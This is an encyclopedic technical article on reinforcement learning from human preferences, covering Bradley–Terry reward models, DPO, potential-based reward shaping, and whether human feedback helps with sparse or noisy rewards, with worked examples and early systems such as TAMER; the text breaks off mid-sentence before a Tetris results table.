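# Reinforcement learning from human preferences, and whether it helps when rewards are sparse or noisy

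## What reinforcement learning from human preferences is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a computer program to behave as people want when nobody can write down a numerical score for good behaviour. People compare samples of what the program does, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the program then learns to behave in ways the network predicts people will prefer. Researchers developed the method on video games and simulated robots. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces its wider fame to the release of the chatbot ChatGPT. People often claim that RLHF also improves exploration and robustness when rewards are sparse or noisy. These terms come from ordinary reinforcement learning.

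### Rewards, sparse and noisy

In reinforcement learning, an agent, the program that acts, learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Its policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In Lambert's example of a thermostat, the state is the room temperature, say 65°F, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many runs, actions that lead to reward become more frequent, and the policy settles on something like "on below 70, off above".

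The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole run:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,r(s_h,a_h)$$

Here τ is the run (a trajectory of states *s* and actions *a*), *H* is its length, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An agent that only repeats whatever has brought the most reward so far may never find anything better. Exploration means trying behaviour whose value is still unknown, and the simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time. This is enough for a thermostat with two actions, because random switching will eventually bring the room into the target temperature range. Acting at random fails when the only reward comes at the end of a long chain of correct actions.

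Such a reward is called sparse. It is zero almost everywhere, so most behaviour teaches the agent nothing. A bicycle lock with four dials is similar, because only one of its 10,000 settings opens it and getting three digits right gives no sign of progress. Designers often respond with reward shaping, which adds reward for intermediate progress. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the added rewards may merely correlate with success, in which case an agent can collect them without ever finishing the task. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the reward but fails to do what the designers wanted.

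Reward noise is random error in the reward score. A bathroom scale that reads up to a kilo high or low each morning has a similar problem. One reading is nearly useless for judging the effect of last night's dinner, but the average of many readings is more useful. Label noise is error or inconsistency in human judgements, as when a tired patient at the optician's compares the same two lenses twice and picks a different one as sharper each time. An agent trained purely by RLHF never receives the task reward, the score that an environment or a programmer would supply, so label noise takes the place of reward noise.

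### A loop of three processes

Writing a reward function can be hard even for a mundane job. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which later authors often cite as the seminal reference for RLHF, mention a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple stand-in will often produce behaviour that satisfies the function and not the cook. Their alternative keeps two networks, a policy and a reward model, and runs three processes side by side:

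1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from that behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who answers which is better.
3. Supervised learning, the fitting of a network to known answers, adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the person's answers so far.

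The policy sends clips to the person, the person's answers go to the reward model, and the reward model sends updated rewards back to the policy. None of these processes has to wait for the others. The person can also call two clips equally good, which the program records as half a vote for each, or say that the clips can't be compared, in which case the program drops the pair.

The loop has to repeat because a better policy produces behaviour that nobody has judged yet. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a resulting dilemma in exploration. The agent can visit situations that look good under the current reward model, or situations that may well be bad but would help improve the reward model. In most systems they survey, the program draws its questions from behaviour the policy has already produced. Christiano and colleagues chose among clips of this behaviour by training several reward models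 and asking people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it worsened performance on some tasks.

The method is practical because the reward model, rather than a person, scores nearly all of the behaviour. Deep reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to score. The 2017 agents, which learned Atari games and simulated robot tasks, received human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing, so cutting the number of questions much further would have saved little. The clips that people judge train the reward model, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that the rest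 still help refine the policy and explore the environment. The method depends on the reward model scoring those unjudged clips accurately.

### From comparisons to a reward

The person never gives a number, so something has to connect the reward model's numbers to the person's choices. The prevalent link is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each item has a hidden strength *p*, always positive, and a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* with probability *p_i* / (*p_i* + *p_j*). Writing the strength as *e^r* allows *r* to be any number at all, and *r* then serves as the reward. For two clips with total predicted rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, each a sum over the steps of the clip, the formula becomes

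$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}=\sigma(R_1-R_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference in predicted reward between two clips gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Training makes the person's actual answers as probable as possible under this formula, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

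$$L=-\big[\mu_1\log P(1\succ 2)+\mu_2\log P(2\succ 1)\big]$$

summed over all comparisons. The weights μ are 1 and 0 when the person picks the first clip, 0 and 1 when they pick the second, and one half each for a tie.

Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a total of 2 and the second a total of 1. Since *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*¹ about 2.72, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they pick the second. Training then adjusts the totals to reduce the loss, which widens the gap between them if the person picked the first clip and narrows it if they picked the second. The size of the gradient for each total equals the probability the model gave to the clip the person did not choose, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

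A contrary answer therefore affects the fit more than a confirming one, but it does not override the other answers. If people chose the first clip in 73 out of 100 such comparisons, the best-fitting gap would be 1, and the 27 dissenting answers would help determine that value. The formula thus allows for label noise, but it assumes that the noise is frequent when two clips are close in quality and extremely rare when they are far apart. People also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to the clips, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. With a gap of 10 between two clips, one mistake produces a loss of 10 without that allowance and about 3 with it.

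The formula depends only on the difference *R*₁ − *R*₂. Totals of 102 and 101 therefore fit the answers exactly as well as totals of 2 and 1, and more comparisons can't distinguish between them. Comparisons can show which of two clips is better and by how much, but not whether either is good. The size of the difference reflects how consistently people choose. Totals of 4 and 2 would imply a preference of 88%, instead of the 73% implied by 2 and 1. Because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero. They also fixed their spread.

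Whether the constant matters depends on the task. If every run has the same length, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If the agent can end a run early, a positive constant favours longer runs and a negative one favours shorter runs. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length runs from their tasks for the related reason that the moment a run ends can reveal information about the goal. In language models, the added term can vary with the prompt, the text a user submits. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the usual training objective. So if an answer to one question has a learned score of 3 and an answer to another has a score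 of 2, the scores don't show which answer is better.

### Judging, demonstrating and rating

The main alternative to human judgement as a source of goals is human demonstration. In imitation learning, the agent copies what a person did, and in inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a reward function from those actions. Both need someone who can do the task, whereas people can often judge a task they can't do themselves. For example, a person cannot easily steer a simulated robot with many joints and a non-human body, but can easily see whether it has fallen over.

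Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe a 2018 experiment that supports this. An agent trained on people's live ratings of its actions did better at the task than the same people did when they performed it themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues add that demonstrations do not in general identify a single reward function, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. RLHF systems can still use demonstrations as a starting point, but a system that has no other source for its goal falls outside the definition.

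People can judge only what the clip shows. The standard scores for the simulated robots in the 2017 work include a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because torques can't be seen on video.

Kaufmann and colleagues argue that using the person's ratings directly as the reward, though simpler, is usually impractical. The person would have to rate the agent at least once in every run, learning would stall while the agent waited for the rating, and people find it hard to give numbers consistently. Christiano and colleagues made the same observation about consistency, which was their main reason for asking for comparisons instead. However, a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Tien and others (2023), which found that reward models trained on so little information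 per answer are prone to attribute reward to the wrong feature of the behaviour.

The same mathematics applies when the judge is not human. Developers of language models now often have another language model compare the outputs, following instructions written by people, which they call reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Experimenters in robotics and control use a cruder substitute called a simulated teacher, a program that looks up the task reward of two clips and picks the clip with the higher reward. Simulated teachers are cheap and repeatable, and many studies rely on them. These studies can show that an algorithm learns from correct answers, but they are poor evidence about label noise unless the experimenters deliberately add errors. Even then, the errors reflect the experimenters' assumptions about how people make mistakes.

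### Preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the objective that RLHF for language models normally uses. The policy π should produce answers *y* to a prompt *x* that earn a high reward, minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

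$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor *Z*(*x*) only makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. Solving for the reward instead gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward last term depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards, the term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the policy alone, with *y_w* for the preferred answer and *y_l* for the rejected one:

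$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

This is the same loss as before, with the policy's log-probabilities in place of the reward model's output. If β is 1 and the policy has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implied preference is 80% and the loss is 0.22.

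Rafailov and colleagues found that, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and conducting single-turn dialogue. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons and samples no new answers from the model during training, so any exploration happens during data collection.

### What people mean by the name

Authors disagree about whether DPO is a kind of RLHF. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) both present it as an alternative to RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues describe direct training on preferences as RLHF without reward learning, but leave it out of their survey's main scope. Lambert puts RLHF and the DPO family of methods in a broader category, preference fine-tuning, and remarks that people now use "RLHF" casually for several overlapping methods.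 DPO is not RLHF if the term means fitting a reward model to human judgements and optimising a policy against it.

The older name for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is preference-based reinforcement learning. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups introduced it independently in 2011, and "RLHF" came later as another term for the same idea. They say that Christiano and colleagues used the older term. Some authors reserve that term for methods that learn a policy from preferences without a reward model, while others use it to mean nearly the opposite. Kaufmann and colleagues use "RLHF" as the wider term, covering corrections, ratings and written comments, and keep "preference-based" for comparisons and rankings. Researchers in robotics and control still usually use the older name. Language-model developers use "RLHF" for a setting with hardly any environment. The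 prompt comes from a dataset, the whole answer counts as a single action, and the episode then ends.

Systems also differ in whether the agent receives a task reward in addition to human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to systems in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the goal. Other systems use both. Zhang and colleagues describe one that trains one agent on the game's score and another on human ratings, then acts on a weighted average of the two policies. When such a system copes with a sparse reward, the human feedback has supplemented the reward rather than replaced it.

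## Why human feedback might help with sparse or noisy rewards

### Where the claim comes from

The editors of an online encyclopedia wrote that RLHF can improve an agent's robustness and exploration, "especially when the reward function is sparse or noisy". They gave no source for this claim, which appears in an undated version of the RLHF entry that the Swiss university EPFL reproduces on its website. By October 2026 they had dropped the condition about sparse or noisy rewards and presented the improvement as an established result, citing Bai and others (2022), which studied a helpful and harmless chat assistant. They now mention sparse and noisy rewards only as a difficulty for earlier methods. They define "noisy" as rewarding similar outputs inconsistently, which is closer to label noise than to random error in a game's score.

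People who repeat the claim could mean any of four things:

- Human feedback is denser than the task reward. People can judge a clip in which the agent scores nothing, and the reward model then gives the agent a number at every step.
- Human feedback steers exploration. The agent spends more time on behaviour that people found promising, and it may find better behaviour nearby.
- Fitting a reward model averages out label noise, because wrong answers about similar clips partly cancel.
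- Human feedback replaces a faulty task reward. The agent never receives the score, so errors in the score can't mislead it.

The density and exploration explanations apply to sparse rewards, and the averaging and replacement explanations apply to noisy ones. Any of the four can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### A lock with twenty choices

Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct choices in a row, each between a left and a right button, and any wrong choice resets it. The task reward is 1 when the lock opens and 0 otherwise. An agent that presses at random needs 2 presses on average to get one choice right, 6 to get two right in a row and 14 to get three. The average for *n* choices is 2^(*n*+1) − 2, or 2,097,150 presses for 20 choices.

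Suppose a person can see how many choices the agent has got right so far, perhaps because a light comes on for each. At every stage the agent tries left in one run and right in another, and the person picks the clip of the run that went better. Before each try at stage *k* the agent must replay the *k* − 1 correct choices, so trying both buttons takes at most 2*k* presses. Over 20 stages this takes at most 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 presses and 20 comparisons.

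The reduction is so large because the comparisons are very informative. The lock has 1,048,576 possible combinations, so identifying the right one takes 20 bits of information. Each comparison settles one of the 20 choices and so provides one bit, the most it can. An agent with only the task reward rules out just one combination with each failed attempt.

Human feedback helps here only because of the lights. Without them, the person would be comparing two clips of a closed lock and would have no reason to prefer either until one showed the lock opening, so human feedback would be as sparse as the task reward. But with the lights, a programmer could connect them to a counter and give the agent a reward of 1 for each correct choice. The agent would need to test only one button per stage, because a reward of 0 would mean that the other button was correct. It would open the lock within 230 presses,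 with at most 210 on wrong first tries and 20 on the final run. The counter works better than the person because it gives an absolute score, while a comparison requires two clips.

Human feedback therefore has an advantage only where people can recognise progress that a programmer can't easily measure. Christiano and colleagues suggested this kind of explanation for their result on the racing game Enduro. In many real tasks, such as scrambling eggs, progress is also easier to recognise than to measure.

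The agent also has to reach a situation before anyone can judge it. Suppose people judged clips from 1,000 random runs and then stopped. About one of those runs would get the first ten choices right, and the chance that any would get all twenty right is roughly 0.1%. The reward model would have good information about the early stages, but its predictions for the late ones would be guesses. The 420-press scheme avoids this because each answer takes the agent one stage further, and the next pair of clips comes from there.

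The agent still has to explore unaided between signs of progress. If the lock had lights only after the tenth and twentieth choices, an agent pressing at random would need 2,046 presses on average to reach the first light. It could then replay the first ten choices, but would need about 1,024 attempts of 12 presses each to find the other ten. The total of about 14,300 presses is far below two million and far above 420. Human feedback can shorten a search by dividing it into parts, but the length of the search still depends largely on the longest part without visible progress.

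### Wrong answers and wrong rewards

The example so far assumes that the person makes no mistakes. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the agent relies on one label per stage, the chance that it gets all 20 stages right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Asking several people about the same two clips and taking the majority answer raises that chance considerably if their mistakes are independent.

| Labels per stage | Total labels | Chance of getting one stage right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
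|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80% | 1% |
| 5 | 100 | 94.2% | 30% |
| 15 | 300 | 99.6% | 92% |

The extra labels require no extra presses because everyone judges the same clips, but they take 15 times as much human work, which is usually the scarcer resource.

A reward model can do better than a separate vote at each stage if the stages have something in common. Suppose the correct button is always the red one. Every comparison is then evidence about the same question, and a majority of 20 labels is right 99.7% of the time, whereas 20 labels spread over 20 unrelated stages would almost certainly include a mistake. Fitting a model averages out label noise by pooling labels in this way. But pooling can also do harm. If red is correct at the first 15 stages and blue at the last five, a reward model that has learned to assign red a higher reward will predict the wrong button with high confidence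 at stage 16.

Averaging labels fails when people share a mistake. If a reflection on the glass misleads viewers at one stage, so that each has only a 40% chance of picking the right clip, a majority of 5 is right 32% of the time and a majority of 15 only 21% of the time. Adding labels makes the majority less accurate because it converges on what people tend to believe.

Noise in the task reward does not change the best policy if the reward is correct on average. If the lock's reward is too high on some days and too low on others, for example, an agent can average over many runs without human help. Whether it is worth replacing this noise with noise in human labels depends on how large each error is and how much each extra run or label costs.

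Replacing the task reward makes much more sense when the reward is wrong on average. Suppose a wiring fault triggers the reward whenever the agent rattles the lock's handle. More data will only reinforce the rattling, while a person can see that the lock is still shut. But this advantage doesn't depend on the reward being sparse, and it lasts only while the reward model is more accurate than the reward it replaced.

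### Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Rewarding progress can teach the agent never to open the lock, a risk that is not reflected in the 230-press count. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for each correct choice, resets carry no penalty, a run ends when the lock opens, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The agent then does best by making 19 correct choices, pressing the wrong button on purpose and starting again, which earns 19 points every 20 presses for as long as the run lasts.

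This has happened in practice. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on reward shaping, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) on an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen reduces the problem to a short track on which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each forward step, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The agent gains 1 from each such pair of steps and can repeat it forever.

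Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this. The designer assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to every state *s*, much as a map assigns a height to every place. When the agent moves from *s* to *s'*, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent the same amount, apart from discounting. On Klassen's track the forward step now earns 2 and the backward step −4. The pair costs 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus.

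The reason this works in general is that the extra rewards cancel along the way. Over a run of *T* steps from state *s*₀ to state *s_T* they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, which doesn't depend on what the agent does. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount from a given starting state, so their ranking doesn't change. As Klassen points out, this preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones, which matters because agents rarely find the exact optimum.

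In the lock, the number of correct choices so far can serve as the potential, up to a constant. A reset after 19 correct choices then loses the agent 19 points, so it gains nothing from deliberate mistakes. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form makes a worse policy look best in some tasks. A designer who knows more about the task may still be able to use such a reward safely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result to the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

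The theorem guarantees that a potential won't change which policy is best, but a badly chosen potential can still slow learning. The ideal choice is the optimal value function *V**, where *V**(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. With that potential, the best attainable return from every state becomes zero and the agent no longer has to plan ahead. In practice, designers don't know *V**, so they have to guess it. In one test problem Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid, receives a reward of −1 per step, and has its moves succeed 80% of the time. Ng and colleagues estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, which gives −12.5 for a square ten steps away.

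Many reinforcement-learning algorithms keep an estimate of how good each action is in each state, starting from an initial guess. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose initial guesses come from the potential makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that receives the shaping rewards. So potential-based shaping amounts to a better first guess, which the agent still has to correct by visiting states and seeing what happens.

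How much a good potential helps seems to vary. Most studies that used potentials to speed up learning tested them on small grids or other simple systems. When *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potentials with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot, the gain in learning speed was marginal. The main benefit was that the potential-based terms were easier to tune, because they were much less sensitive to their scale.

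### Preferences that reflect regret

RLHF does not require a learned reward to have the form that Ng and colleagues described. Whether it comes close depends on how people choose between clips. The standard formula assumes that they compare the total reward in each clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that people more often judge whether the agent made good decisions.

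They express this with two terms. The optimal advantage of an action compares the best return the agent can expect after taking that action, *Q**(*s*,*a*), with the best it could have expected in that state:

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every other. The regret of a clip is the sum of the advantages over its steps, with the sign reversed. It measures how much the agent's decisions in the clip reduced its expected return. The regret model of preferences keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but sums each clip's advantages instead of its rewards.

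Suppose the lock's task reward is −1 for every press until it opens. After 19 correct choices the agent is one press from the end, so *V** is −1. A wrong press earns −1 and leaves 20 more to make, so *Q** is −21 and the advantage is −20. At the first stage, a wrong press has an advantage of only −1, since it wastes a single press. The reward inside a one-press clip is always −1, so the standard model predicts that a person will choose between the right and wrong buttons at random. The regret model predicts the person will pick the right button 73% of the time at the first stage and almost always at the last.

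The evidence that people judge this way comes from an earlier study, from 2022, by some of the same researchers, which found that a set of real human preferences was more probable under the regret model than under the standard one. Knox and colleagues claim only that the regret model describes human preferences better than the standard model does, not that it always describes them.

Suppose they are right, but the developers of an RLHF system still use the standard formula. The developers fit numbers that, added up over a clip, explain people's choices. If those choices reflect regret, the numbers are approximately the optimal advantages, and the developers use them as a reward without realising it. Knox and colleagues show that this mistake can be beneficial. Adding Ng and colleagues' extra term to the original reward, with the ideal potential *V**, gives exactly the optimal advantage. If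 the learned numbers are exact, they therefore leave the best policies unchanged, and the agent can find the best action from the immediate reward alone.

This is the best theoretical support for the idea that human feedback makes a sparse reward dense. In the lock, the agent would receive 0 for every correct press and a penalty for every wrong one, from the first press onwards. The additional information comes from the people, who can only choose in this way if they recognise which of two situations is closer to success. Where they can't, as with the lock without lights, their answers won't contain the advantages.

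The researchers tested the idea on small grid worlds with a simulated teacher that answered according to regret. In each of 100 worlds, they fitted a function to 100,000 answers and trained a standard algorithm, Q-learning, on it. Q-learning learned faster from this function than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantages. The setting was favourable because the answers were plentiful, free of errors and generated by the regret model itself. In a related experiment, the researchers drew three-step clips from randomly chosen starting states. An experimenter who can choose starting states can show the teacher any part of the world without the agent having to find its way there.

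Approximation errors bring back the problem of the circling bicycle. Comparisons can't determine the overall level of the learned numbers, so the best action in a state may score above or below zero. If the numbers along some loop (a path that returns to its starting state) add up to more than zero, the agent will circle forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the run, even in a task where it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared an agent that treats the learned numbers as a reward with one that takes the action with the highest number. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which would do better.

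They also found a partial remedy, which is to include in the clips some steps from after a run ends, when nothing further happens. This pulls the learned value of the best action in each state towards zero. They still warn developers against relying on the standard formula, because an arbitrary bias for or against ending a run often remained.

### Whether exploration becomes easier

A dense reward helps an agent only in states where the reward is accurate, and the agent has to reach those states before people can judge them. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn from comparisons with as few environment steps as it needs with the true reward.

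Their method puts a program between the algorithm and the people. The program starts with a set of candidate reward functions and one fixed run that a random policy produced. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new run, the program checks whether the remaining candidates give roughly the same difference in reward between that run and the fixed one. If they do, it returns that difference without any human input. If they don't, people compare the two runs many times, and the program converts the share of votes into a difference in reward and drops the candidates that don't fit. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the set of candidates is, and doesn't grow merely because the algorithm runs for longer.

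The proof rests on three assumptions. The true reward function must be among the candidates. The algorithm must tolerate small errors in the rewards it receives. The formula relating reward differences to people's choices must be known and steep enough everywhere that a larger difference always makes the preference noticeably more consistent. The Bradley–Terry formula is steep enough.

A judge who never makes a mistake may not give the program enough information to find the best policy. Suppose a run can end well, middling or badly, and that one policy always ends middling while another ends well or badly with equal probability. A perfect judge always ranks the three endings correctly, but the ranking doesn't show which policy is better on average. The program also needs to know how much better "well" is than "middling", and it can work this out only from how often people disagree. Wang and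 colleagues prove that without this information, or without knowing the formula that relates disagreement to differences in reward, the best policy can be impossible to identify. In their theory a known amount of label noise is useful, but this doesn't show that RLHF copes well with every kind of noise.

The steepness condition also raises the guaranteed number of questions for long runs. This number grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the formula over the possible differences in reward. With the Bradley–Terry formula, this factor is about 26 if two runs differ by at most 1, and about 480 million if they can differ by 10. These are upper limits, and a real system might need far fewer questions. But they reflect a real difficulty, because when one run is far better than another, nearly everyone picks it, and the votes provide little information about the size of the gap.

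The result is encouraging about the resources needed to use comparisons, but it doesn't help with exploration. If the algorithm explores poorly with the true reward, it explores just as poorly with comparisons that reflect the same reward. Wang and colleagues state that their method leaves exploration to the underlying algorithm. They also consider learning a full reward function before training the policy. They argue that, without a good collection of existing data, gathering the necessary clips requires exploration at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. Theoretical results for fixed datasets avoid this difficulty by assuming that the dataset already covers the relevant behaviour well.

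The lock example shows why comparing human feedback with random play exaggerates the benefit of feedback. If the agent can see the lights, it can remember which buttons caused a reset at each stage and try one it hasn't tested. It will then open the lock within 230 presses, with no human feedback and no reward until the end. Human feedback reduces exploration most when the agent's own method of exploring is poor, as random pressing is, or when people understand something about progress that the agent can't observe.

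In later theoretical work, exploration remains a separate part of the algorithm. In *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Du, Winnick and colleagues (2024) assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. Their algorithm alternates between learning a reward model from comparisons and improving the policy with that model held fixed. To keep the agent exploring beyond the states it knows well, the algorithm adds an exploration bonus to the learned reward and starts runs from states reached by a mixture of all its earlier policies.

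With these additions, Du and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the best possible one, up to an approximation error, as the data grows. Because each reward model is used for many policy updates, human answers make up a small share of the data. In an experiment with 22 states and 5 actions, the number of questions was 0.96% of the number of environment samples when each reward model was used for 50 updates, and 0.25% when it was used for 200. The mixture of earlier policies comes from an exploration algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning that Agarwal and others published in 2020. Du and colleagues calculate that the version with human comparisons needs as many environment samples as the ordinary algorithm, plus those that produce the clips for people to judge.

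## The first systems: live ratings and pairwise comparisons, 2008 to 2018

Most of the theory above came after the systems it helps explain. In the earliest systems, a person watched an agent act and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. Knox and Stone (2008) set out the design in *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), and researchers who built later live-rating systems extended it or reacted against it. Other groups began asking people for comparisons in 2011.

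### How TAMER learns from two keys

A reward that comes only at the end of a task doesn't show which earlier actions deserve the credit. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive trainer removes most of this difficulty. The trainer understands where an action is likely to lead and can judge it soon after seeing it. Each key press therefore labels something the agent has just done, and predicting these labels is ordinary supervised learning.

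The agent goes through the same cycle at every time step:

1. It checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the last step. Approval counts as a positive number and disapproval as a negative one.
2. If the trainer pressed a key, the agent compares that number with the one its reward model predicted and adjusts the model to shrink the error. If not, it leaves the model alone, because the trainer may be distracted or may have stopped, satisfied with the result.
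3. It predicts how the trainer would rate each action now available and takes the one with the highest prediction.

In the first versions the reward model was a weighted sum of features, numbers that a programmer has chosen to describe the situation. If **f** stands for the features, **w** for their weights and *h* for the trainer's rating, the adjustment is

$$\mathbf{w}\leftarrow\mathbf{w}+\alpha\,(h-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f})\,\mathbf{f}$$

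where α is a small step size. With a single feature equal to 1, a weight of 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, a rating of 1 leaves an error of 0.8 and raises the weight to 0.28.

This is enough when the agent acts slowly. In fast tasks the agent has already taken other actions by the time the trainer reacts, so TAMER spreads the credit for each key press over recent actions. Each time step receives a share equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it, given an assumed spread of reaction times. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed reaction times spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a key press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

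TAMER has no exploration rule, and Knox and Stone found that it often didn't need one. When the agent does something bad, the trainer disapproves until that action's predicted rating falls below another's, and the agent then tries the other action. With the lighted lock, one disapproval per wrong button would be enough if the model could tell the stages apart. Knox and Stone accept that relying on the trainer to guide exploration fails for actions whose value the trainer doesn't know.

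### Why the agent looks only one step ahead

A TAMER agent maximises the next rating and ignores all later ones. Knox and Stone originally reasoned that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when rating it, so the agent doesn't need to add up future ratings.

Another reason not to add up human feedback like an ordinary reward was that doing so had often produced "positive reward cycles" and unintended behaviour in earlier studies, which are cited in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015), Knox and Stone traced the problem to people's habit of approving more than they disapprove.

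Suppose a trainer approves each time a robot steps towards a door, does nothing when it steps back, and ends the run when it gets there. A robot one step from the door earns 1 by finishing. If it steps back and forward forever, it earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and with discount factor γ this adds up to

$$\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\dots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The total exceeds 1 once γ is above about 0.62, and at 0.9 it is 4.7, so a far-sighted robot would pace in front of the door instead of walking through. A TAMER agent compares only the predicted ratings for its next step, 1 for forward and 0 for back, and walks through. The pacing robot, like the circling bicycle, can collect reward repeatedly without reaching its goal, though here the cause is a trainer's generous ratings rather than a programmer's oversight. This loop would not arise if ratings equalled the optimal advantage, which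 is never above zero.

Because the agent looks only one step ahead, it can't choose a low-rated action now to get a better result later, so the trainer's ratings have to account for long-term consequences. Knox and Stone left open what to do when the results of an action are hidden or arrive too late for the trainer to judge it promptly.

### A fast start in Tetris and Mountain Car

The first test was Tetris. A programmer described the board with 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the count of holes, and the agent chose where each piece should land. Nine people trained agents, four of them with no background in computer science. The instructions on Knox and Stone's *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines on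 average. Knox and Stone set this beside published results for programs that learned from the game's score:

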